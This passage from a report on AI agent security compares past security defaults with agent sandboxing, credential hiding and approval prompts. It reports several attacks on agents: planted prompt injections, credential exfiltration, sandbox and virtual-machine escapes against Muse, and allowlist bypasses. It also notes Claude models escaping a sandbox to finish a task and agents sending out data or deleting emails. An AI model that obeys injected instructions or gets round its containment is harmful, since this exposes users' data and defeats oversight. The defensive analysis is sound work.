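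The share of page loads using HTTPS rose from under half to nearly all, the largest measured change in any of the five cases, but the default did not cause it. Google waited until almost every site had HTTPS before switching on the warning for the rest. The figures measure encryption rather than harm, and nobody has counted the attacks it prevented.

### A second step at login

Two-step login requires something besides the password, usually a confirmation on the user's phone, so a stolen password is not enough to get into the account. Google made it available to all account holders in 2011 and spent years encouraging people to turn it on. In May 2021 it announced that it wanted to move all its users to two-step login. That October it said it would enrol 150 million accounts automatically by the end of the year and require YouTube creators to use two-step login, as Fortune (2021) reported.

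In February 2022, Kim (2022) announced in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification and that account compromises among them had fallen by 50%. SC Magazine's *Google mandatory two-step verification cut compromises in half* instead reports that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. That comparison could overstate the effect if Google began with accounts that already had a phone number attached, because those accounts may have been safer to begin with.

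The protection was somewhat less convenient for Google's users, and people who lost their phones could find it harder to get into their accounts. It initially reached 150 million people, but Kim writes that billions use Google's products.

Password theft has no clear start date, but criminals were doing it well before 2011. Even the accounts that Google enrolled first therefore got protection by default more than ten years after the thefts began.

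### The lags compared

| Protection | First widespread harm | Available as an option | On by default | Adoption lag | Announcement to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows firewall | August 2003 (Blaster) or September 2001 (Nimda) | October 2001 | August 2004 | 1 year, or 3 from Nimda | 12 months |
| Automatic updates | August 2003 (Blaster) | By 2004, in Windows | 2008, in Chrome | About 5 years | None: on from Chrome's launch |
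| Two-step login | Before 2011; no clear date | 2011, at Google | 2021, for some Google accounts | More than 10 years | 9 months to the first 150 million people |
| Encrypted web traffic | October 2010 (Firesheep), approximate | 2022, as a Chrome setting | October 2026, in Chrome | About 16 years | 12 months |
| Blocking of internet macros | 1995 (Concept) or 1999 (Melissa) | 2016, for companies | July 2022 | 27 years, or 23 from Melissa | Under 6 months |

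The lags range from one year to 27, so knowing that defaults improve after attacks doesn't help much in predicting when. The last column varies much less. Nearly all the delay came before a company publicly committed to a change. After that, it began delivering the change at scale within a year, even when customers objected along the way.

An announcement by Meta or OpenAI that it will switch on a protection for agents by default would be much better evidence that the default is coming than the discovery of another attack. The default still wouldn't be certain, since Microsoft briefly withdrew its macro block, but the announcement would narrow the range of likely dates from decades to months.

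### What made companies act

Visible harm explains well why Microsoft switched its firewall on by default. Microsoft already had the firewall, Gates' memo and a service pack that could have switched it on, but it left the firewall off by default until the Blaster worm struck, then decided within three days to turn it on.

Visible harm can speed up the move to protection by default, but it is neither enough on its own nor always necessary. The Melissa macro virus was front-page news in 1999, yet Microsoft did not block macros from the internet by default for another 23 years. Encrypted web traffic spread without any comparable outbreak. Blaster may have had more effect than Melissa because its victims had done nothing except fail to install an update, while a macro virus needed someone to open a document, which made it easier to blame the user.

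In all five cases, a single company could change the setting for a very large number of people. That control made the defaults possible but does not explain their timing, because Microsoft controlled Office throughout the 27 years. The control was also not always complete. Google could make Chrome warn about insecure sites, but it could not install certificates on them.

Ease of compliance fits the dates better. Let's Encrypt gave site owners a free way to adopt HTTPS, and Chrome changed its default once almost all of them had done so. Microsoft made its firewall tolerable by adding exceptions for printers and ordinary programs. For two-step verification, Google could rely on the phones people already carried. Companies that used macros had no similar help, and one with hundreds of useful spreadsheets had to find them, decide which to trust, and move or sign them.

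This partly answers the worry that something other than attacks caused defaults to tighten. For web encryption, cheaper protection probably mattered more than any attack. For the firewall, the attack determined when it was switched on by default, but the reduced cost may be why it stayed on. Premise 2 is still true because it requires only that the pressures be identifiable, but a forecast based on attacks alone would miss the effect of falling costs.

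Large customers pushed both for and against safer defaults. They complained about insecure software before Gates' memo, and in 2003 worms disrupted their networks. The US government later ordered its agencies to adopt multi-factor login, and Kim cites that order as part of the move towards it. But large customers also had the most old software to protect. Organisations could get around several of the new defaults through central control of the firewall, trusted folders for macros, and the lack of warnings for many internal sites. Agent makers will probably offer business customers similar exceptions, and attackers will look for them, as they did with Conficker and the macro label.

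### Why macros took longer than logins

The contrast between two-step login and macro blocking depends partly on when the count starts. Google offered two-step login for ten years before enrolling anyone automatically, while Microsoft made its block on internet macros the default six years after first offering it to companies. But the macro weakness had been public since 1995, and Microsoft relied on the warning bar for most of the time between then and the change.

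Microsoft most likely waited so long because blocking macros broke things that paying customers had built. Their finance departments relied on spreadsheets that Microsoft had encouraged them to automate, and they had enough influence for their complaints to matter. In July 2022, Microsoft undid a change it had already started to release because of feedback.

Google's users had less to lose and less power to object. A second step at login takes a few seconds and does not stop any document from working, and most of the users were not paying for their accounts. Google could also enrol them in batches and pause if too many got locked out, while Microsoft had to coordinate several products and update schedules.

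The warning bar may also have delayed the macro block. Microsoft could cite it as a protection, but it left the decision to users, who were badly placed to make it. Agent makers could fall into the same habit if they respond to each new attack with another approval prompt.

Asking the user to confirm a large payment is more like the login protections. It takes a few seconds and still allows every task, so a maker can add it easily. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is more like the macro block, because it rules out whole tasks. If macros are a guide, makers will leave protections of that kind optional until they find a version that blocks fewer tasks.

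### Protections that never became defaults

These five cases share the weakness of Project VAIL's list, since all of them succeeded. Their lags therefore understate how long protection usually takes.

Gmail and Outlook still do not turn on end-to-end encryption for ordinary messages, although programmers have had it since Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Email now travels over encrypted channels, as Project VAIL notes, but the mail companies at either end can still read it.

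End-to-end encryption for email lacked several things that helped the other protections. Both people need compatible software and each other's encryption keys, so one company cannot switch it on for messages to everyone. A provider that can't read the mail also can't easily search it or filter spam, and a user who loses the key can lose years of messages. The harm is also hard to see, because people may never find out that someone else has read their mail. WhatsApp was able to turn on end-to-end encryption for about a billion people in 2016 because it controlled the software at both ends of every conversation.

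Encryption for home devices has stalled for a different reason. A website's owner gets a certificate by proving control of the site's name. Thompson and colleagues explain that nobody can do this for an address like 192.168.0.1, because millions of home networks use the same one. Most traffic to routers and similar devices on local networks therefore still goes over plain HTTP, and Chrome's new default does not apply to it. The risk is lower because an attacker has to be on the same network, but free certificates and a powerful browser maker were not enough to remove it.

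Premise 1 is therefore true of many successful products but is not a general rule. It is most reliable when one company can add the protection without breaking much, and least reliable when strangers have to cooperate. Meta could make Muse ask before every deletion without consulting anyone. But if a protection required people to sign their emails so that an agent could verify who wrote them, the Lisbon traveller's agent could rely on it only after Marta, the airline and the hotel had all adopted it. Encrypted email has lacked that kind of cooperation since 1991.

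## Isolating the agent and hiding its credentials

Isolation means running an agent in a confined environment, so that a compromised agent can reach only limited data and systems. It is a good first test of premise 4, that makers can protect agents without making them less useful, because browsers and phones have relied on it for years. Muse and Dots also launched with it.

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey a malicious instruction. Take the Lisbon hotel review containing an instruction for AI assistants to forward the guest's mail to a stranger. Training might lead the model to ignore that line, and a filter might remove it before the model reads it. Isolation can protect the mail even if both fail, by giving the agent's computer no network route to the stranger.

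Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same distinction between training and filters, which shape what an agent tends to do, and containment, which limits what it can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's programming agent a harmful prompt. In 24 of 25 runs of that prompt, the agent sent cloud login details from the computer to an outside server. The request came from the agent's own user, so there was little to mark it as an attack. Blocking the connection would have stopped the theft even when the model followed the prompt.

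The barrier also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. Microsoft argues that a control inside the agent's own environment is "one tool call away from being bypassed". It recommends leaving the agent fully capable inside that environment and enforcing the limits from outside. It thinks this matters more than the number of approval prompts.

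### Browsers and phones

Google's Chrome confined the code in web pages from its launch in September 2008, so an attacker who took over the process that displayed a page still could not freely read the computer's files. Plug-ins such as Java and Silverlight needed wider access. Google dropped support for them in 2015, and websites that depended on them stopped working in Chrome. In 2018 Google also put different websites in separate processes, which increased Chrome's memory use by 10 to 13%.

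Confining apps was easier on phones, which had fewer old programs to break. Apple's App Store and Google's Android Market both opened in 2008, and from the start the two phone systems kept each app away from other apps' private files. The Mac was harder because its developers were used to more freedom. Apple made confinement a condition of its Mac app store in 2012, and the makers of BBEdit, a popular text editor, pulled the program from the store two years later. They brought it back in 2019, after Apple loosened the rules.

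Like the phone makers, Meta and OpenAI had new products and no customers who relied on unlimited access. OpenClaw is more like the Mac, because it began with full access to its owner's computer and people built skills and habits around that access.

### Muse's design at launch

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the design that Meta launched in September. Sheasha is a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, so this is Meta's own account. Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, and letting it run unattended in their inboxes "didn't always work out as planned". Meta designed the system on the assumption that an attacker might already control the agent.

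The outermost barrier is a virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer with its own operating system. Each user gets a separate one, which holds the agent's browser, the user's files and the login details for any service the user connects. An attacker who controls the agent in one virtual machine should have no way into another user's, or into Meta's systems.

The agent's loop, workspace and tools sit in a container, which is a second barrier inside the virtual machine. A container has its own files and network connection, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine around it. It therefore uses fewer resources than a second virtual machine but is also weaker, since a flaw in the kernel can give an attacker a way out. Meta tries to reduce that risk by blocking some requests from programs in the container to the kernel. A program with full administrator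 rights inside the container also has only ordinary rights outside it.

The safety services run outside the container. One of them uses separate AI models to check the main model's inputs and outputs for planted instructions, among other things. Because the container confines the agent, a hijacked agent can't switch this filter off.

Meta routes everything the agent exchanges with the outside world through a gate called Sentinel, which the agent cannot override. According to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, Sentinel halts the agent when it tries to transfer money, complete a purchase or send an email.

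Muse's agent also never sees the user's real passwords. Mathrubhumi reports that it works with stand-ins called "surrogate tokens", while the real details stay in encrypted storage. Typically, the agent in such a design puts the stand-in into its request to, say, the airline, and a service outside the container swaps in the real password as the request leaves. An attacker who persuades the agent to reveal everything it knows gets a stand-in that is useless anywhere else. The agent can't see unencrypted payment details either. A one-time card number offers similar protection because a thief can't use it again after the purchase.

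These barriers do not keep the user's data from Meta. The language model runs outside the virtual machine, so Muse has to send the model the text it is working on. Muse also sends Meta some data about how the system is running.

### Dots

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar design in which each dot has its own cloud computer. A dot can sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords without exposing those passwords to the model, as Engadget reported at the launch.

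Search Engine Journal reports that the read-only mode for background research has the strictest limits, and that neither the dot nor the user's custom rules can lift them. Most other agent protections can be turned off. On ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, administrators can also separately disable a dot's browser, its network access or its use of the cloud computer.

On 2 December, OpenAI let dots sign in to supported websites with logins from ChatGPT's password manager, 1Password or the user's phone. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that with 1Password, the user picks a saved login, checks the website's address and approves, and the password goes to the browser without the model ever receiving it. This does not protect a password that the user pastes into the chat or leaves in a document.

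Even when the password is hidden, an attacker who hijacks the dot can use any account it is signed in to. Once the user has approved a login, the dot stays signed in until the website ends the session or the user clears the dot's cookies. But the attacker can't take the password and use it later from another computer, or try it on the victim's other accounts. OpenAI also requires users to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password, which should make it harder for a hijacked dot to lock its owner out.

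Hiding payment card numbers has the same limit. Tom's Guide notes that a dot can make approved purchases with a card the user has already saved on a shop's website. The agent doesn't need the card number for that, so hiding it prevents card theft but not a bad purchase.

Both companies also give their agents ways to reach users' own computers. Users can connect a dot to their PC and let it control the machine, and Meta offers a Muse app for the Mac. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, installed the Mac app and found that Muse could read all of his text messages, which he believed he had refused to share. A Meta executive replied that message syncing is off unless the user turns it on, according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. Whichever account is right, the virtual machine could not keep Aten's messages from the agent once the app had copied them there.

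### OpenClaw

The April 2026 version of OpenClaw that Pirch and colleagues tested did not use a sandbox unless the owner set one up. In February the consultancy Thoughtworks, which had restricted OpenClaw on its own managed systems, advised people who wanted to experiment with it to run it on a separate machine, or at least under a separate user account, and to assume that an attacker would get in. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* also calls limits on outgoing traffic the most underrated protection. This advice is sensible, but few people will keep a spare computer for their assistant.

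In a May 2026 post about their plans, OpenClaw's developers described a new component called fs-safe, a shared library that checks whether a file operation stays inside its assigned folder. If a programming mistake would make a plug-in write outside that folder, fs-safe blocks it. The developers stress that fs-safe is "not a sandbox", since a plug-in with permission to run any command can still do anything those commands allow.

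A second component, Proxyline, sends OpenClaw's network traffic through a gateway that the owner has to provide, along with its rules. The gateway can block chosen addresses and record where the agent tried to connect. But the developers admit that some kinds of software running alongside OpenClaw can bypass it.

According to the post, some of this work was finished and some was still research. It does not announce a sandbox that is on by default. Both components make it easier for an expert to confine OpenClaw, but they do much less for someone who installs it and changes nothing.

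### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested how much isolation helps by attacking four self-hosted agents, using the recommended default settings where possible. The first was OpenClaw. IronClaw is a rewrite of the same idea that puts security ahead of features and runs many of its tools in small sandboxes. Nanobot is deliberately minimal, with a core loop of under 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, which the chipmaker Nvidia released in March 2026, leaves OpenClaw unchanged and runs the whole agent inside a container with a filtered network connection.

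The researchers wrote 16 attack scenarios in which the attacker either sent the agent messages or had got a malicious skill installed. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that the researchers reset to a clean copy before every test. They judged the result using monitoring software in the operating system, which recorded whether the forbidden event, such as a change to a protected file, happened, rather than relying on the agent's replies. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials.

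All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, 11 against NemoClaw, and 7 each against IronClaw and Nanobot. The table below groups the attacks by target. A smaller total means some attacks did not apply because the agent lacked the targeted feature.

| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected commands or downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
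| Data belonging to other users or skills, and the agent's memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent's own program, settings and stored secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Activity and audit logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The third row covers attacks on what a sandbox is supposed to protect. Only 2 of 15 worked against the three agents that had a sandbox. Small mistakes let the researchers change IronClaw's settings and extract NemoClaw's standing instructions, but they couldn't get passwords from the owner's files through any of the three agents. All five attacks worked against OpenClaw, which had no sandbox.

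The three sandboxed agents fell to 23 of the 28 other attacks that applied. NemoClaw is the clearest example because it is OpenClaw running in a sandbox. The sandbox stopped the agent from damaging the computer or fetching arbitrary web pages, but inside it, one person's messages, another person's secrets and every skill's output still shared the same space. Two attacks worked on all four agents. One person could get an agent to reveal what another had told it in confidence, and an outsider could get it to message people it had no reason to contact.

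Some of these results matter less for a personal agent. Three of the attacks involved information about or belonging to other users of the same agent, which is a risk for an assistant shared by a family or office but not for one that talks only to its owner. Muse and Dots give each user or agent a separate computer, which should prevent this kind of leak, although Pirch and colleagues did not test hosted agents. Nanobot's result makes its default settings look more secure than they are, because the researchers turned on its sandbox, as the project's documentation recommends. The sandbox is off by default and works only on Linux.

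The choice of language model made a large difference to OpenClaw's security. The main tests used Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download. With GPT-5.5 instead, only five of the 16 attacks worked, but the researchers did not adapt their attacks to the new model, to save money, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. The switch hardly affected IronClaw, where six attacks worked instead of seven. A cautious model can therefore make up for some missing barriers, but an owner who switches to a cheaper model may lose that protection without noticing.

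### Muse's barriers under attack

Muse has all the layers that OpenClaw lacked, and researchers have found ways through most of them. The earliest known problems were in the outermost layer, the virtual machine. In *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, Koebler (2026) reports that Meta's engineers found several flaws there in the weeks before 8 September. According to internal documents and an unnamed source at Meta, at least one could have let an ordinary user break out of their virtual machine and read sensitive company databases. Several flaws were in the Linux software that runs the virtual machines, and at least one was related to a weakness that became known in July.

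Meta executives wrote in an internal post that the repair work began on 27 August and took a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched 12 days after the work began, so some of it apparently continued once the public had access. The engineers reduced what the agents could reach on Meta's systems and restricted which network addresses the agents' machines could contact.

Koebler's source called some of the fixes "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is one anonymous person's account, and Meta told Koebler it was proud of its safety work. Koebler also points out that a security push before a major launch is not unusual. Such a push is meant to find flaws before customers arrive. The source's claim that managers wanted fixes that would not delay the launch is more worrying.

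More problems emerged after the launch. In late September, Meta added a clearer safety warning to Muse because an outside researcher had reported a flaw that could expose a user's virtual machine, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). Multiplayer.it's *Corsa contro il tempo per un bug da 300.000 dollari* reports that the researcher Patrick Wardle found that other programs on a user's computer could take control of that user's Muse. The attacker didn't need to break into the virtual machine, because the owner's computer could already give the agent orders.

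The most complete test came from NebuSec, a team of security researchers. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that, starting from a single malicious web page, they ran their own code inside the agent's container, got past Sentinel, and copied the user's conversations and memories to an outside server. They could also rewrite those memories. They then broke out of the container and took full control of the virtual machine, where they could reach the login details that Meta had hidden from the agent. By November, Meta had patched the flaws they found.

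Every barrier protecting the owner of that Muse had failed, but the outer one, the virtual machine, still protected everyone else. NebuSec did not show a way from the virtual machine into Meta's systems or another user's data, and TechRadar reports no sign that criminals had used the flaws. Giving each user a separate virtual machine therefore limits what an attacker gains from each break-in. It doesn't limit the number of break-ins, because thousands of agents might read the same malicious page, and each would be compromised separately.

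Anthropic's experience with its own products suggests that the parts a company writes itself are usually the weak points. Its custom software for checking outgoing traffic failed, while the standard isolation tools proved dependable. Muse fits this pattern only partly, because both Meta's own Sentinel and the widely used Linux software underneath it had weaknesses. NebuSec used an automated system to help develop its attacks on the Linux kernel. If such systems keep improving, a barrier's years of use will be weaker evidence that it is secure.

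Because Meta hosts Muse, it could at least fix these flaws for every user at once. But Muse had been public for only about three months, so the lack of a known large breach is weak evidence that its barriers are strong enough.

### The cost to usefulness

Isolation has inconvenienced users surprisingly little. Anthropic gave its programming agent, Claude Code, a sandbox that lets the agent change files in its workspace but blocks network access by default. Because the agent could work freely inside those limits, it asked for permission 84% less often.

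Isolation caused some practical problems for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Cowork at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so users couldn't use it at all if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's loop outside, and only the code that the agent executes still runs in the virtual machine. Business customers also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic responded with activity records that administrators can collect afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring.

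These drawbacks are much smaller than those of Microsoft's macro block or OpenAI's Lockdown Mode. A user who asks Muse to book a flight probably never notices the container. This supports premise 4 for hosted agents and helps explain why Meta and OpenAI included isolation at launch without waiting for a disaster. The drawbacks are greater for OpenClaw, because many owners installed it so that it could use their own files and programs.

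### Harm within the access users grant

Isolation doesn't restrict the access that the user has deliberately given, which makes it easy to live with but is also its main limit. Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Muse to help sell some items on Facebook Marketplace, and it sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Engadget reports that Robb had ticked "allow always" for a message that included the pickup address, thinking the agent would check with him each time. The agent used a permission it had, so a stronger virtual machine would not have stopped it. The same is true of Summer Yue's agent when it deleted emails.

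An attacker can also use an agent's legitimate access. Claude Cowork could send data only to approved addresses, but these had to include Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could get a user's files out through that service. Anthropic fixed the problem, and its description of the incident, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," applies well beyond Cowork.

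Email is the clearest example of this problem. The agent booking the Lisbon trip has to read Marta's thread and reply to her, so a planted instruction could make it send the thread to somebody else from the same account. The password would stay hidden and the agent would stay in its container, because the message would leave through a service the user had approved. Thoughtworks concludes that a sandbox only separates what people are willing to let an agent access from what they are willing to let it lose.

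Makers can prevent some accidents by giving agents fewer permissions. Claude Cowork lets users share a folder that the agent can edit but not delete from, which would rule out accidental deletions there. Similarly, Dots' research mode removes every app tool that sends or changes anything. But a dot in that mode can't tell Marta when the flight lands, because it needs permission to send a message. Someone has to decide when it may send one.

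## Permissions and approval prompts

A permission lets an agent take a type of action, such as reading a mailbox or sending email from it, and normally lasts until someone withdraws it. An approval is the user's consent to one action, such as sending a particular message. Permissions should exclude everything the agent has no reason to do, and approvals are for the risky actions that remain.

An approval prompt protects users only if they read it, understand what will happen and refuse when something is wrong. If they click "Approve" just to dismiss it, the agent does what it would have done without asking. The click still leaves a record of consent, which could affect who is held liable for a mistake. Computers and phones have used such prompts for nearly twenty years, long enough for researchers to measure how well they work.

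### Windows Vista

Most people used Windows XP with full administrator rights, so any program they opened could change any part of the system. In January 2007 Microsoft released Windows Vista to consumers with a feature called User Account Control (UAC), which ran programs with ordinary rights. When a program needed more, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to continue or cancel.

*User Account Control* (2008), by Microsoft vice-president Ben Fathi, reports that in Windows Vista's first months, people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions. They approved 89% of the prompts, and 91% after the first service pack. Most of the programs were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a lab study, only 13% of participants could explain why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were clicking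 out of habit.

The prompts had more effect on software companies. Many programs unnecessarily required administrator rights, and the resulting prompts annoyed the companies' customers. David Cross, a Microsoft manager who worked on UAC, told a conference in 2008 that it was meant to annoy people. By August of that year, the number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149.

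Windows 7, released in October 2009, showed fewer User Account Control (UAC) prompts. By default, it no longer asked for approval when users changed Windows' own settings. In an early test version, those settings included UAC itself, and the blogger Long Zheng showed that a malicious script could turn it off without a prompt. Microsoft fixed this before the release, but reducing the prompts still weakened protection, because malware could exploit the rights that Windows 7 silently gave to some of Microsoft's own programs.

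Agent makers can expect less help from developers in reducing approval prompts than Microsoft got. A game's developer could rewrite the game to need fewer permissions, but an agent asked to send an email will always need permission to send it.

### Android

Until 2015, Android showed people a list of permissions when they installed an app, and they had to accept the whole list or do without the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the list during installation, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

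Android 6, released in 2015, moved permission requests to the moment when an app needs access. A map app might ask for the phone's location when someone taps "Directions", and a user who refuses can keep the app. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks in *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs*. The participants accepted 84% of requests and said they were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they had granted. They often decided by considering whether that kind of app should need the access it requested.

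Users still understood permissions poorly. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei et al., 2021) found that only 6.1% of users could accurately infer from Android's wording what a group of permissions covered. Asking at a better time seems to help people judge whether a request makes sense, but they still often don't know what they are granting access to.

An agent's permissions are even harder to picture. A phone app with calendar access does what its developer programmed it to do, but an agent with the same access might do something different every day, depending on its instructions and what else it has read.

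### How people approve agents' actions

The best measurements for agents come from programming. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026).

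As with Vista, a high approval rate could mean that nearly all the actions were fine. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did not know its purpose. According to Willison, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. Testers also caught less as sessions went on, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

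Paid testers may care less about a stranger's project than about their own files, and Anthropic had an interest in promoting a replacement for the prompts. But even if people rejected such commands three times as often on their own computers, they would still approve more than half of them.

Many users turn off the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or chosen "don't ask again", and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. OpenClaw's developers say, without giving figures, that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them and that their users switch within minutes to "YOLO mode", which lets the agent continue without asking.

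These figures may not apply to Muse and Dots. A request to pay an airline £180 is easier to judge than a line of code, and a personal agent probably makes fewer requests an hour. But its users are less technical, and many will answer on a phone while doing something else.

### "Allow always"

Matt Robb's Muse agent gave buyers his home address after he had chosen "allow always" rather than "allow one time", Engadget reports. Robb at first said the agent had shared the address without permission.

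By choosing "allow always", Robb gave standing permission to send his address to people who had not yet made an offer, although he was looking at one message and probably thinking about one buyer. He could read the whole message and still miss this, because it didn't show who would receive his address later. If Muse had offered "allow for this buyer", he could have avoided most repeat prompts without sharing his address with every other buyer.

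Jason Aten, the columnist whose text messages Muse could read, argues that even if he clicked something without realising, a design that leaves people surprised by what they have shared is bad. If there was a prompt, it failed to make clear to him what he was sharing.

### Rules that nobody can follow

An allowlist is a list of people, commands or websites that the agent may deal with without asking. It reduces approval prompts, but someone has to write it correctly. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe what went wrong in two commercial agent products that their team at IBM attacked, with permission, in 2025.

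One of the products helped programmers fix bugs. A project's owner would read a bug report on GitHub and add a tag to start the agent. The product's developers regarded the tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could put instructions in the report, inside a link with no visible text. The agent would read them in the raw text, but even a careful owner would have approved the report because it looked ordinary.

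The agent could run only commands on an allowlist, and the developers had left out the obviously dangerous ones. But two of the permitted commands, normally used to search for files and edit text, can also start other programs. The software also did not check its list of banned commands when a request matched the allowlist, so an attacker could attach a banned command to a permitted one. The IBM team used such gaps to take control of the computer hosting the agent.

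A subtler problem with OpenClaw is that its permission settings can conflict. Eykholt and colleagues examined its code as it stood in February 2026 and found allowlists for the whole installation, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated rules about which takes priority. An owner who forbids something in one place and allows it in another has to know which setting applies. An automatic audit may miss a mistake because the settings are valid, even though they differ from what the owner meant. The researchers did not count how many owners get this wrong, so the risk is a judgement based on the design.

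OpenClaw's developers have since made the approval check inspect commands nested inside other commands, and the prompt now highlights them. They accept that deciding when to ask for approval is harder, because a fixed list doesn't account for whether a command fits the current task. They are experimenting with approvals that take the task into account.

### An email to the wrong person

Suppose the Lisbon traveller tells the agent, "Send my arrival details to the other speakers." The details are in the thread with Marta, so the agent decides to forward the thread. Further down, Marta has written that one of the speakers, Paul, was hopeless last year and that she invited him only out of politeness. The email would be harmless if it went to Marta, but sending it to Paul could damage two working relationships. No attacker is involved, the agent knows every recipient, and the user asked for the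 message.

Makers could have agents ask for approval less often and only for the riskiest actions. OpenAI lets users of Dots write Custom Rules that set which actions the dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. Such rules work well for deletions and payments, where the risk depends mostly on the kind of action. They are less useful for the email to Paul, because the user probably sends harmless messages to the same people every week. A rule that lets the agent email known contacts without approval would allow this email, while a rule that requires approval for every email would show it to the user, probably after many harmless ones.

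Tom's Guide recommends the stricter rule, in which the user approves the exact wording and recipients each time, and warns that a dot may not understand the nuances of a relationship. This is reasonable advice for a few important emails a week, but a user who wants an agent to handle fifty a day would go back to clicking "Approve" without reading.

A prompt could also show the real effect of an action. ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature that OpenAI launched for dots in November, shows the merchant, items, total cost and card before the user confirms with a fingerprint or face scan, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. Those details cover most of what a buyer needs to know and fit on a phone screen.

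The effect of an email is harder to show. "Send arrival details to six speakers?" is accurate but doesn't help the user spot the problem. Showing the full text would reveal Marta's remark only to users who scrolled down far enough. "Paul will see that Marta called him hopeless" would stop almost everyone, but the software could write that prompt only if it had already detected the problem.

Permissions could expire. Android has offered "Only this time" for location, camera and microphone access since 2020, and it can withdraw permissions from apps that nobody has opened for months. Expiry would have limited how long Muse kept giving out Robb's address. It wouldn't help the Lisbon traveller, whose agent sends the damaging email minutes after being told to. Limiting the permission to named people wouldn't help either, because Paul is one of the people the traveller named.

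A spending cap limits the loss from a bad purchase even if no one reads the approval prompt. A similar cap on email messages or recipients would stop an agent from writing to a thousand strangers, but a single email would still be enough to offend Paul. An agent can also misread a cap as a request to buy something. Tom's Guide suggests telling a dot that a $100 budget for a coffee maker is not an instruction to buy one.

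Undo is the best remedy for mistakes that stay inside the user's own accounts. If an agent could move emails to the trash but couldn't permanently delete them, an accident like Summer Yue's would take only a few minutes to fix. But the user can't take back an email to someone else once the recipient has read it. Gmail can hold a message for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "Send". An agent could hold its messages for an hour, since nobody is waiting at the keyboard, but the user would still have to notice the mistake in that time.

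### A second model as reviewer

The remaining remedy is to have another AI model check each action before the agent takes it. A reviewer model can read the whole thread every time without getting tired. If it sees Marta's remark and sees that Paul is a recipient, it could well stop the email or suggest sending only the flight times.

Claude Code's version, called auto mode, sends each proposed tool call to a classifier, a model that labels actions safe or unsafe. According to Help Net Security, the classifier tries to block actions that are destructive or irreversible, or that affect systems outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

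In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode would have let through 11%. In flagged sessions from real use, those with manual approval were a little over twice as likely as those in auto mode to end in harm that the user had not asked for. That advantage is smaller than in the experiment, and the comparison may be skewed because cautious users may choose different settings from careless ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on simulated attacks, and improvements cut the share that the classifier missed from 12% to 7%.

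besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a less encouraging independent test, in which researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich wrote 128 scenarios about routine jobs, such as restarting a service or clearing out old files. They varied how precisely the user had specified the task, how much damage a mistake could do and how risky the action was. Auto mode's reviewer missed a large share of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

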